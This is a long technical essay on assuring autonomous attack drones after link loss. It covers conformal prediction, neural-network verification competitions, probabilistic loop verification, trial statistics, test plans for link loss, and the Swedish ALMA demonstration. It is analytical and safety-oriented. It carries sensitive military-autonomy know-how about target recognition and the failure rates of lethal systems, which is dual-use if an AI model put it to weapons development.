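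Running several programs on one camera image gives even less independence. Wang and colleagues selected more than 12,000 difficult images from 685,000 by finding those in which most of their four trackers had several competing candidates at once. Images selected this way can't show how often trackers fail together in general, but they show that adding trackers won't reliably help where look-alikes are the problem.

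A second viewpoint should help more. *VL-UniTrack* (2026) combines views from a drone and from the ground. Its overlap score was 0.552 out of 1 when the target was fully hidden, compared with 0.510 for the best competing method, and 0.798 when the target had left the picture. However, a drone probably can't receive the ground view after communications loss.

### Conformal prediction

A recogniser usually gives one label. Conformal prediction turns its scores into a set of possible labels, such as "tank or tractor", with a guarantee that the set will contain the true label a stated share of the time.

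Suppose engineers have 99 vehicles with known labels and calculate how poorly the correct label fits each image. If a new vehicle comes from the same mix, the misfit of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it lands among the ten worst 10% of the time. The program therefore keeps the set of labels whose misfit would not be among the ten worst. This set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, however bad the recogniser is, but a bad recogniser produces large sets.

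One safeguard is to have the drone attack only if the set contains "tank" and no other label. But the guarantee that a set contains the correct label is an average over all vehicles, not over the ones the drone attacks. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the average need not hold for subgroups. Among the 202 vehicles, a 99% guarantee allows about two errors, and both could be civilian cars with "tank" as their only label. Half the attacks could then be wrong without violating the guarantee.

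The guarantee also depends on the new vehicle coming from the same mix as the old ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes this as the method's main assumption and says it is violated too often. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held on familiar images but failed when the images or the mix of diagnoses changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) shows that the guarantee fails when hard cases become more common, even if each type of case stays the same. This would happen, for example, on a battlefield with more smoke and more damaged vehicles than the test range.

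Conformal prediction can fail severely when the data change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested it on tables of data from the COVID-19 period, using prediction sets meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time. They contained it 84% to 99.9% of the time during validation, depending on the task, but 12% to 100% of the time on later data. Programs designed to detect distribution shift raised the alarm for every task, so they couldn't distinguish harmless changes from disastrous ones. On a drone, such a program might abort every flight, or its users might learn to ignore it.

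Engineers can restore the coverage guarantee by collecting new labelled examples wherever conditions have changed, but this is much harder behind enemy lines than in a hospital. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) tests a correction that uses unlabelled examples instead, on handwritten digits and small photographs. The correction recovered some of the lost reliability but produced larger prediction sets. A drone that attacks only when the set contains a single label would therefore refuse more often.

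Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, deal more openly with the assumption that new surroundings fit the model. They give one probability that a camera-guided system stays safe if the surroundings fit, and another that the surroundings do fit. They estimate the second from recordings made in the new surroundings, and have tried this on a simulated waypoint task and a toy problem in which a car climbs a hill. A drone's operators would need such recordings, labelled with the correct answers, before launch. They could then at least judge how far to trust the guarantee in a place they had recorded.

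### The cost of refusing to attack

Each of these checks stops the drone from attacking when the identification is uncertain. A stricter cut-off reduces wrong attacks but misses more valid targets. Suppose it lowers the share of targets found from 95% to 80%, and the share of civilian vehicles misread as targets from 1% to 0.1%. Searching the area then produces an average of 1.6 correct alarms and 0.2 false ones, so the share of alarms that are false falls from 51% to 11%. The drone also finds 0.3 fewer targets per search on average, and soldiers under fire from a missed target may consider that a serious loss.

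Refusal rates can also vary with the situation. Lee and colleagues found that, with a single cut-off that refused 5% of known objects overall, the refusal rate on road scenes ranged from 0% to 37% depending on an object's size and whether it touched the edge of the image. Comparing each object only with others of similar size and position narrowed the range to 2.6% to 5.8%. A buyer who saw only the 5% average would not know that a weapon might refuse a third of its valid targets in some situations.

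A system that can refuse objects doesn't always refuse many known ones. *SAM3-O2D2* refused 5% of known objects. Only 0.27 percentage points of that came from the second model failing to confirm real objects, and the rest came from errors by the first model.

Timing is a harder problem for a weapon. The camera's view of the target is usually clearest just before impact, but the hypothetical drone described earlier can't turn away during its last 2.5 seconds, so it has to abort before then, using a poorer image. A rule that requires certainty before aborting may trigger too late.

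### Does machine recognition make attacks more precise?

Supporters of autonomous weapons have long claimed that machines could choose targets better than people. *Warfare* (2026) quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of such weapons in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." Fear and exhaustion do lead people to shoot at the wrong things, and neither affects a recogniser. But Johnson was describing human weaknesses, and he gave no figure for how often a machine hits the wrong object.

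Colijn and Podar reply that the promised precision depends on classifying objects, and that classification gets worse as a war changes the conditions the software learned from, such as the uniforms armies wear. The white paper contains no measurements either, and some of the dangers it describes, such as a weapon that resists being shut down, seem remote from a small drone with a fixed recogniser. Its argument about changing conditions is much stronger, and the results from photographs and medical data support it. Those results can't show how large the effect would be for a military recogniser, which may have much better training data for its task.

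The two sides are also partly arguing about different things, because "precision" can mean hitting the object aimed at or aiming at the right object. Target lock can plausibly improve the first by keeping the drone on the marked lorry when jamming would have cut off the pilot's video. The success rates from Ukraine are some evidence for the first kind of precision but none for the second, because they count only hits.

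Wood and colleagues think that concerns about "last mile" autonomy are generally about reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes. If so, measurement could settle much of the dispute. A fair trial would give human pilots and onboard software the same mix of targets and civilian vehicles under the same jamming, and count the wrong strikes by each. Neither *Warfare* nor Colijn and Podar cite such a trial. Until someone publishes one, the claim of better precision is fairly credible for target lock, where a human has chosen the object, but unproven for software that chooses its own.

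## What can be proved about a neural network before launch

Developers can test a recogniser on thousands of images, but it may still fail on one they never tried. Formal verification covers every image in a stated set. Engineers define the set and a rule about the network's outputs, and a program searches for an input in the set that breaks the rule. The program may find one, called a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time without an answer.

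Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a very long but fixed formula. It consists of artificial neurons, which each multiply their inputs by fixed numbers and add up the results. In the most common design, a neuron passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero.

### A proof by hand

Take an invented network with one input and two neurons. The input $x$ is a change in the brightness of an image, from −1 (much darker) to 1 (much brighter). The neurons compute

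$$a=\max(0,x), \qquad b=\max(0,-x),$$

and the output $y=a+b$ is the resulting fall in the score for "tank". A fall of 1.5 would change the label, so the engineers want to prove that $y$ always stays below 1.5.

Exact search relies on each neuron being either on (passing its sum along) or off (giving zero). Once the program has fixed which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula, and its largest value is easy to find. If only the first neuron is on, $y=x$, and if only the second is on, $y=-x$. Both values are at most 1. The neurons can be both on or both off only when $x=0$, which gives $y=0$, so the rule holds in every case.

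Two neurons have four on/off combinations, but 300 neurons have $2^{300}$, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical tools avoid trying them all. In the example, once a tool has shown that the two neurons can't both be on for any $x$ above zero, it can discard every case where both are on.

Bounding methods don't track combinations. The simplest passes a whole range of values through the network instead of a single number:

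| Range of $x$ | Range of $a$ | Range of $b$ | Range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The first row doesn't prove the rule because 2 is more than 1.5. No brightness gives $y=2$, but the calculation doesn't account for the fact that $a$ and $b$ can't both be 1. Splitting the range at zero fixes this, and the other two rows together prove the rule. Splitting the range until every piece passes is called branch and bound.

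A tighter bound makes splitting unnecessary here. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $a$ and $b$ never exceed the straight lines $(1+x)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, respectively. When the program adds these lines, $x$ cancels out, so $y\le 1$. The best current tools combine such lines with branch and bound, and process thousands of pieces in parallel on graphics processors.

### What the tools can handle

The classic problem set is ACAS Xu, 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify them in 2017, some proofs took seconds, some took days and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

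That result comes from an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. The main track had 24 problem sets, up from 16 in the contest that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. "Solved" includes finding a counterexample, though, and 1,182 of its answers were counterexamples. Its results varied a lot between problem sets:

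| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs covered | Average time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 2 min | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
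| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | Changes of 1 step in 255 to every pixel | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Changes of 1 to 15 steps to every pixel | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove rules about it. The tool proved every rule about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the problems unsolved on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers use more complicated operations, and some of the VGG-16 rules concern a single pixel. No tool proved any rule about the traffic-sign networks.

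These shares also don't show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images, because the problem-setters often removed cases that were too easy. A better guide is a test of six networks that their developer had trained to make proofs easier, in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image. One network labelled 83.5% of small colour photographs correctly, and the tool could prove that 66.0% would keep the correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps in 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, labelled 57.2% correctly, and the tool found proofs for 35.5%. So a buyer who insists on proofs may get a recogniser that makes more mistakes.

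Verification tools have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next best reported 123. That may be a real advance, but a tool that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well, because the problem-setters had removed most cases with counterexamples.

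The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, which seems essential before anyone relies on such a tool for a weapon. The proofs should also account for rounding. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a drone's chip rounds its results, which can change the answer in borderline cases.

### A proof about pixels is not a proof about tanks

Engineers can state rules for ACAS Xu because its inputs are five numbers describing the aircraft, such as distance and speed. For the rule "If the other aircraft is far away, do not advise a sharp turn", they can write the condition as a range for each number. A recogniser's inputs are thousands of pixel values, and nobody knows a formula for which combinations show a tank.

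Researchers therefore start from one labelled photograph and define the set as all images close to it. The proof shows that the network gives every image in the set the same label, but not that the label is correct. If the network mistakes a tractor in the photograph for a tank, the same method might prove that it makes this mistake on every image in the set.

The sets are also tiny compared with what a drone encounters. A change of one step in 255 is roughly what camera noise might cause, while a cloud passing in front of the sun changes the pixels far more. One competition problem set, MetaRoom, covers camera movement directly, but only movements of up to 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards, or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 rules. Each movement proof covers 0.02 millimetres of travel, so covering the last 400 metres of an attack would take 20 million proofs.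 At one second per proof, that is about 230 days of computing for one straight approach to one tank under one lighting condition. MetaRoom's scenes are indoors, where objects are close and the picture changes faster with movement, so each proof could probably cover more of an outdoor flight. However, the proofs would also need to account for the drone swaying and the tank possibly moving.

Verifying an object detector has the same problem. For a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used detector, α,β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one box would still identify the same object after small pixel changes. This addresses the risk that a drone loses its target, but a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank is more dangerous to civilians. Ruling that out would require defining the set of all images without a tank, which is no easier to write down.

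Some researchers replace the missing set with an image generator. In one benchmark, a network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, using four other numbers to vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Together they form a single network with five inputs, so engineers can write a rule such as "the estimated distance must stay close to the requested distance". The verifier α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 rules and found counterexamples to 12.

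This is an improvement because five numbers can describe a much wider variety of images than small changes to one photograph. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If its training photographs included no burnt-out tanks or vehicles under camouflage nets, those objects may be missing from the set, and the proof won't reveal the gap. Someone still has to show that the generator's pictures cover the place where the weapon will fly, which again requires comparing them with real images.

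### Proofs about the whole loop

An area limit restricts where the drone goes, and one wrong output from the network won't necessarily take it out of bounds, because the next image may correct the error. But a rare error can be serious if it tends to happen near the boundary. Engineers can account for both by analysing the camera, network, steering and motion together. They replace the camera and network with a statistical model of their errors, then calculate how likely the drone is to break a limit.

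A hypothetical drone estimates its position once a second by comparing the ground with stored images. Its permitted region has a middle and a rim. A wrong estimate sends it from the middle to the rim, or from the rim out of the region. After a correct estimate, it stays in the middle or returns there. Recordings show an error rate between 1% and 3% in the middle and between 5% and 10% on the rim.

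Let $m$ and $r$ be the probabilities that the drone is in the middle and on the rim. At the highest error rates, they change each second to

$$m' = 0.97m + 0.90r, \qquad r' = 0.03m,$$

while $0.10r$ is the probability that it leaves during that second. If the drone starts in the middle, repeating this 15 times gives a 4.0% chance of leaving. The lowest error rates give 0.7%. Over ten minutes the range is 26% to 83%, so the same network could be acceptable for a short final approach and hopeless for a long search.

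The calculation assumes that each error is independent of the one before, but if the stored images of an area are out of date, the drone may misjudge its position for several seconds in a row. If every error lasted at least two seconds, any error in the middle would take the drone out of the region, and the worst-case chance over 15 seconds would rise from 4% to 35%.

### Unified verification and validation

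Peper and colleagues automated this kind of calculation and added a test of whether the error model fits a new place. The munitions directorate of the US Air Force Research Laboratory partly funded the work, although neither case study involves a weapon.

Their method first divides the space into small tiles, places the system in each tile and records the output of its perception software. They use the counts to calculate a range for the probability of each output. If 10 of 200 outputs are wrong, for example, the measured error rate is 5%, but the usual 95% range for the true rate is 2.4% to 9.0%. A probabilistic model checker then searches possible sequences of events, as with link-loss logic, but also tracks their probabilities. It finds the lowest chance of success that those ranges allow.

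In the first case study, a simulated vehicle on a 12-by-12-unit field has to get within 2 units of a waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barrier on two sides. It has only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's position. Peper and colleagues used 576 tiles with 200 estimates in each. The method guaranteed a success rate of at least 69% from the far corner of the field and at least 84% from a starting point near the waypoint.

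These guarantees are very cautious. In four sets of test runs under the original conditions, the vehicle succeeded every time. Much of the gap between the guarantees and these results probably comes from the tiles, because the method must allow for the worst position within each one. In a separate trial, reducing the tiles from 1 unit to half a unit raised the guarantee from 3.6% to 99.98%. The guarantees in the main results were only 69% to 84% with the same half-unit tiles and confidence level, and the paper doesn't seem to explain the difference.

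In the second case study, a car in a simple game has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy pictures. The method guaranteed a 99.91% chance of reaching the top from two starting points. At both points, the car is already on the final slope and moving fast. By the game's standard equations, it would reach the top within four steps even with its throttle in reverse, so the result is very weak evidence about the network's position estimates. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that systems with complicated motion are hard for their method, because it produces either an enormous model or an overly pessimistic one.

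### Does the error model fit the place of use?

For each tile, Peper and colleagues use recordings from the new place to calculate the probability that the error rates still lie within the original ranges. A result near 1 means the old model probably still describes the tile, and a result near 0 means it doesn't. The overall score is the median over all tiles.

In the waypoint study, the score was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the original surroundings and zero in all ten altered ones, where the researchers had shifted the waypoint estimates by 2.45 to 3 units. A drone's operators could easily use such a score to reject a mission. However, the shifts were so large that the vehicle's success rate fell to 50% or less. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't establish whether those surroundings fell outside the model. A weapon's users would care most about the smaller shifts,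 since they would probably notice a change that made half their attacks fail.

The median is also a questionable choice for safety, because up to half the tiles can fit badly without lowering it, and a drone could leave its region through any of them. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with few recordings give unreliably low scores. But their mathematical guarantee for new surroundings applies to the most conservative version of the method, which uses the worst tile.

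Even at face value, the two probabilities combine to give modest assurance. In the tests of fit, the model checker guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. The method guarantees nothing if the surroundings don't fit the model, so a fit score of 0.65 to 0.78 lowers the overall guarantee to about 38% to 45%. Engineers can widen the error ranges to make a new place more likely to fit, but this lowers the guaranteed success rate because the model checker must then allow for worse errors.

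Engineers have applied some of these ideas to real vehicles. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables by sonar, without GPS and with limited communications. Its developers verified parts of the complete loop and the networks that interpret the sonar images, and used simulation to check their models. During the mission, they also recalculated where uncertain currents might take the vehicle. A weapon's onboard monitor could make a similar calculation for wind.

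### Which operator limits these proofs can support

Proofs are strongest for networks that work with a few measured quantities. One competition problem set tests whether a small neural controller keeps a simplified quadcopter stable. The verification tool α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, proving stability in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12, within time limits that averaged under half a minute. Weapon makers could use the same tools to prove that a network obeys a rule such as "within 75 metres of the boundary, never steer towards it". The proof would assume that the measured position is correct and that the model of the drone's motion is accurate. In the quadcopter problems, that model is a neural network trained to approximate the physics.

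For a drone that navigates by camera, an analysis of the whole control loop can help show that it will stay within a permitted area or strike only a fixed point, such as a bridge. Instead of assuming that the position estimate is never off by more than 50 metres, the analysis uses the measured probability of a larger error. That probability is valid only if the recordings used to measure it resemble the place of use and the model accounts for persistent errors. If the drone has a reliable position from another source, a verified geofence is better because its proof doesn't depend on the network. Enforcing the deadline and the limit on the number of attacks requires only a clock and a counter.

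A limit to one marked lorry is much harder to verify. Engineers can use the same kind of model for the tracker, assuming that it may switch to a neighbouring lorry each second and never switches back. If the chance of switching is between 0.1% and 0.3% a second, the chance of ending on the wrong lorry after 15 seconds is between 1.5% and 4.4%. The calculation is exact, but the switching rate has to come from trials with similar lorries, roads and weather. If the system selects targets onboard, engineers would also need to know how often the recogniser mistakes each kind of civilian vehicle for a target. A proof about pixels cannot supply either rate, so the assurance depends on the quality of the testing.

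## How much testing is needed, and when it stops counting

If a drone flies 20 realistic trials without breaking a limit, that is encouraging, but a drone that breaks a limit in one flight out of ten would have a 12% chance of the same record. Engineers can calculate how many more trials they need to rule out such a drone.

### Trials without a failure

Let $p$ be the chance that the drone breaks a limit in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, engineers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

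$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. A drone that fails at least 1% of the time would then pass at most 5% of the time. The chance that a drone that passed is good also depends on how many bad drones developers submit, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

If one trial fails, engineers have to add the chance of exactly one failure, which could occur in any of the $n$ trials:

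$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05.$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Engineers also have to choose the number of trials beforehand. If they plan 299 trials but extend the series to 473 after one failure, a drone with a 1% failure rate gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If they fix the fault instead, the count restarts at zero because the earlier trials tested a different drone.

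American test ranges already set a standard as strict as the last row for the components of flight termination systems, which destroy missiles under test if they stray. Those components must be 99.9% reliable with 95% confidence, according to *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025). Engineers can switch a component on a bench thousands of times, but each test attack on a moving lorry takes a drone, a vehicle, a crew and a stretch of range. At an assumed $1,000 each, 2,995 drones would cost about $3 million even if none survived, which might be less than the cost of the vehicles, crews and range.

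The public figures for terminal guidance support much weaker claims. The ten hits in ten launches reported for The Fourth Law's module are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Lorenz Meier, chief executive of the drone software company Auterion, claimed a 100% hit rate in first deployments in Ukraine but did not expect it to last, according to The Decoder. A perfect score means little without the number of attacks, since five hits out of five would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Ukraine's procurement trial in September 2026 required two hits in at most three attempts, which a drone that hits on half its attempts would have a 50% chance of passing.

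A trial tests an operator limit only if the drone has an opportunity to break it. If the target is the only vehicle on the range, 299 perfect strikes test the drone's aim but not its ability to avoid hitting a bus.

### One range, one afternoon

The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated flights over one range are not independent. Suppose that low sun makes a drone break a limit in half its attacks, that it never does so otherwise, and that the sun is low on one test day in 20. The overall failure rate is then 2.5%. If the engineers fly all 299 trials on one randomly chosen day, they have a 95% chance of seeing no failure. If they fly 13 trials a day on 23 randomly chosen days, the chance is still 31%. It falls to about one in 2,000 only if every flight takes place on a different day.

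A range has one set of roads and trees, and often the same few target vehicles, which the developers may have photographed for their training data. Another hundred flights there give a more precise estimate of the failure rate at that range, but almost no information about the failure rate in a town. A test report should therefore state how many places, days and vehicles the trials covered, as well as the number of flights.

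### Simulation, recordings and live flights

Nobody will fly thousands of drones for every version of the software, so developers have to get most of their evidence from cheaper tests.

In a pure simulation, the guidance software flies a simulated drone through a simulated world. A computer can run thousands of these flights overnight and cut the link at a different moment in each. But the images are computer-generated, and a generated tractor may be easier or harder to classify than a real one. Engineers can avoid this problem by feeding the software real footage that people have labelled. However, recorded footage doesn't respond to steering. If the software turns towards the wrong lorry, the footage still shows what the original camera saw, so this test can measure recognition errors but not what the drone would do next.

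Hardware-in-the-loop testing puts the drone's actual computer on a bench and connects it to a simulator that supplies the signals its camera and other sensors would send. This can reveal a processor that is too slow or a computer that restarts during a dive. Agte and colleagues report that the qualification of onboard flight termination units includes such tests, along with fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault and check that the unit recovers.

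Live flights add wind, vibration, a dirty lens and real radio interference, and they can also include simulated elements. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes a US Navy demonstration on 11 December 2025 in which two real target drones flew autonomously and responded to two simulated enemy aircraft. The US Air Force has flown its XQ-67A drone with a similar mixture, but Lynn notes in *General Atomics’ XQ-67A drone flew a test combining integrated mission systems* that the service released no performance figures. For an attack drone, engineers could fly the real aircraft over an empty field and send its abort logic a simulated detection of a child beside the target. The flight would test whether the drone turns away in time in real wind, but not whether its camera would have spotted the child.

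To combine these tests, engineers can estimate the failure rate for each set of conditions and weight it by how often those conditions occur. Suppose simulation gives a failure rate of 0.2% in clear weather and 4% in fog, and a tenth of missions take place in fog. The overall rate is then 0.58%, and more than two-thirds of the failures happen in fog. Most live flights should therefore take place in fog, especially because simulators tend to render fog poorly.

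### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation finds rare failures slowly. A search program instead scores each simulated flight by how close it came to breaking a limit, for example by the distance between the impact and the nearest civilian vehicle. It then changes the conditions slightly, perhaps with thicker smoke or an earlier loss of the link, and keeps the changes that reduce the distance. It repeats this until the drone hits a civilian vehicle or the program runs out of time. Developers can work on fixing a failure found this way, but they can't tell from the search how often it would occur, because the program favors conditions that lead to failure.

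Engineers can estimate the rate of wrong strikes by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for the difference. Suppose the drone can hit the wrong lorry only when smoke hides the right one and a similar lorry is nearby, which happens in one flight in 1,000. If 200 of 1,000 simulated flights in these conditions end in a wrong strike, the overall rate is 20% of 0.1%, or 0.02%. Random simulation would need about a million flights to produce 200 wrong strikes. The correction depends on the one-in-1,000 figure, which somebody has to measure in the field, and the method can't find failures whose causes aren't in the simulator.

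### Checking the simulator

A simulator also needs validation. Engineers usually predict the result of a live flight, fly it, and compare. Comparing only the number of failures is a weak check. If the simulator predicts a 1% failure rate, 50 live flights with no failures would fit that prediction, but a drone with a true failure rate of 2% would also have no failures in 50 flights 36% of the time. Engineers learn more from each flight by comparing measurements, such as how far the drone drifted and when its tracker lost the target.

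To check simulated images, testers can photograph a scene, build a simulated copy of it and run the recogniser on both. The recogniser has to make the same mistakes on the simulated picture as on the photograph, even if the simulated picture doesn't look realistic to a person.

A simulator's agreement with ordinary flights is weak evidence that it is accurate in the rare cases where engineers need it most. Engineers should therefore recreate some of the simulated failures on the range and check that the simulator reproduces failures that first occurred in live flights. The errors in NASA's calculations for its falling drones show that these checks matter even when the physics is simple.

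### What a link-loss test must include

Weapons that must fly without a link are awkward to test because test ranges normally depend on one. Range authorities require a missile under test to end its flight quickly if its safety link deteriorates too far, according to Agte and colleagues. In some older systems, losing a continuous tone from the ground could trigger destruction after a time-out. If the weapon and the range share a link, cutting it could destroy the weapon before testers see how it behaves without the link.

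One solution is to give the range a separate safety link that the weapon's guidance can't use. Another is an autonomous flight termination system, which stores the permitted area on board and determines when to end the flight. NASA first flew test hardware for such a system in 2006, and they are now standard on American space launches. Agte and colleagues report that the other US services have not yet adopted them.

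The test crew then has to cut the link under conditions in which the drone could plausibly do the wrong thing:

| Condition | What the crew does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before a target is marked | Cuts the link while several vehicles are in view | The drone with target lock attacks anything |
| Loss after a target is marked | Cuts the link early, midway and in the last seconds | The drone hits an unmarked object or attacks after its permission expires |
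| Returning link | Restores contact briefly, several times, and once sends an order to stop | The time limit restarts, or the drone ignores the order |
| Civilian objects in view | Parks a similar civilian lorry nearby, or drives an unoccupied one across the drone's path | The drone hits it, or continues when it should abort |
| Degraded navigation | Withholds the satellite position, or supplies a false one on the bench | The drone leaves its region or continues after losing a trustworthy position |
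| Target gone | Removes the target after launch | The drone attacks something else or searches past its deadline |

The crew should write down the correct response to each test before the flight. Otherwise, someone can later describe a strange manoeuvre as a cautious one. The crew should also cut the incoming and outgoing links separately.

Some errors have two causes, so tests need to cover combinations of conditions. Four moments of loss and three versions each of the link, the civilian objects, the navigation and the target give 324 combinations. A crew can test every pair of conditions in 18 flights or fewer. But the design error described earlier, in which a drone attacked a lorry on an old mark, occurred only when the link failed, returned and failed again, with the pilot taking over in between. A plan based on pairs could easily miss that sequence, so simulation and model checking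 have to cover the longer sequences.

### The Swedish demonstration of January 2026

BAE Systems Bofors, the Swedish subsidiary of the British arms company, demonstrated a cheap loitering munition called ALMA at Karlskoga in January 2026. Its recognition software came from Scaleout Systems, a company of about 20 people founded by researchers at Uppsala University. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, someone pressed a button to start the system. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, found several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. People had set its parameters, including a map of the area, and a pilot stood by to take over.

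The drone selected its target onboard, since no human marked the vehicle. It is unclear whether the exercise also tested communications loss, because accounts conflict on whether the link stayed up. The Tom's Hardware headline claims "zero external comms", while the article says that the mission didn't need communication. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported a continuous connection throughout the exercise.

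Scaleout's own statements don't settle whether the link was cut during the test. Its home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, claims that the drone did not rely on continuous radio links to adjust its flight path. Andreas Hellander, its chief executive, told TechRadar in *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that the recognition software ran at −18°C "without connectivity". The company's longest account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), opens with a drone that has no network connection. Its description of the test mentions no external computing and no operator involvement during the pursuit, but doesn't mention anyone cutting the link.

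These statements are mostly consistent if the drone had a working link but didn't use it. A standby pilot needs a link to take over, and TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* reports that the operator could still have intervened. This reading seems the most likely, and it means the drone never had to detect a lost heartbeat or respond to it.

The accounts may not all describe the same flight. Tom's Hardware treats the test in Scaleout's February post as a separate one. Hellander gave the same temperature for the BAE demonstration, which suggests a single event, but the post lists the target types as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, with no engineering vehicle.

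The flight does show that a small drone can search, choose and attack using only its own computer. That is worth knowing, and one success is enough to show it. As evidence about reliability, one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95%. It also leaves these things open:

- whether the drone would leave a civilian vehicle alone, since none of the accounts mentions one in view
- what it would do if the link failed, or if a pilot called off the attack and the link then failed
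- whether it would stay inside its area with poor navigation
- how it would perform in a town, in summer, or against a vehicle under a camouflage net
- how many rehearsals failed.

Scaleout says the drone can switch to a higher-ranked target that appears mid-mission. A useful second test would therefore bring a civilian vehicle into view after the drone had chosen the correct target.

Scaleout did cut a link in June 2026, at a Swedish Air Force demonstration with two ground computers. Tom's Hardware reports that one lost its connection, kept recognising objects at full speed, and sent its stored detections in order of priority when contact returned. This was a valid test of how the recognition software handles disconnection. But a ground computer has no permission to attack, so the test couldn't show whether a drone would keep or drop that permission.

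### Changes that undo the evidence

Test results apply to a particular drone in particular conditions, and a change to either can make them irrelevant. A software update that doesn't change the recogniser may still slow the processor and delay an abort. A new camera can also leave the recogniser unchanged but give it a different image of the same tank.

New training data can make a recogniser more accurate on average and still introduce new errors. Suppose an old model misreads 100 of 10,000 test images and its replacement misreads 80, but only 40 of the images are misread by both. The new model then makes 40 mistakes that the old one didn't. If one of them is misreading an ambulance, the better average doesn't make up for it. Developers should compare the two versions image by image, and keep some of the test images out of training so that the score doesn't just reflect memorisation.

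Test results can stop being valid when a weapon moves to a new theatre, even if the weapon hasn't changed. Hellander told TecnoAndroid that a model trained in a desert won't work well in a city. Fortune (2025) reported that many American drones couldn't perform under Russian jamming in Ukraine. The V-BAT, a surveillance drone from the American company Shield AI, passed rigorous Ukrainian jamming tests only after eight months of changes in 2024. Those changes presumably made some of its earlier test results obsolete.

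A new recogniser affects every estimate of how often the drone strikes the wrong object, so the trials behind those estimates have to start again. The evidence for a separate geofence or arming device still counts.

### Frozen versions and signed mission files

Judging whether old evidence still applies requires knowing exactly which software is on the drone. After testing, developers can freeze a version and calculate a hash of its files, which works like the checksum described earlier but is longer. Scaleout says in its sales brochure *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026) that its platform records every version of a model with a hash of the package that produced it.

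A hash shows that a file has changed but not who approved it, since anyone who alters the file can compute a new one. A digital signature solves this. The approving officer's computer signs the file with a secret key, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create new signatures. Scaleout offers signed models only to enterprise-tier customers, but signing seems like the wrong feature to omit from a weapon to save money.

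The mission file, which holds the permitted area, the deadline and the other operator limits, needs the same protection. For flight termination units, planners prepare the boundaries before loading and protect them with a signature during loading, according to Agte and colleagues. Changes in flight require extra verification and explicit approval from the range. A weapon's mission file should also name the approved software version, so that the drone cannot arm if it is running a different one. The file also needs an expiry time, because an old file still has a valid signature.

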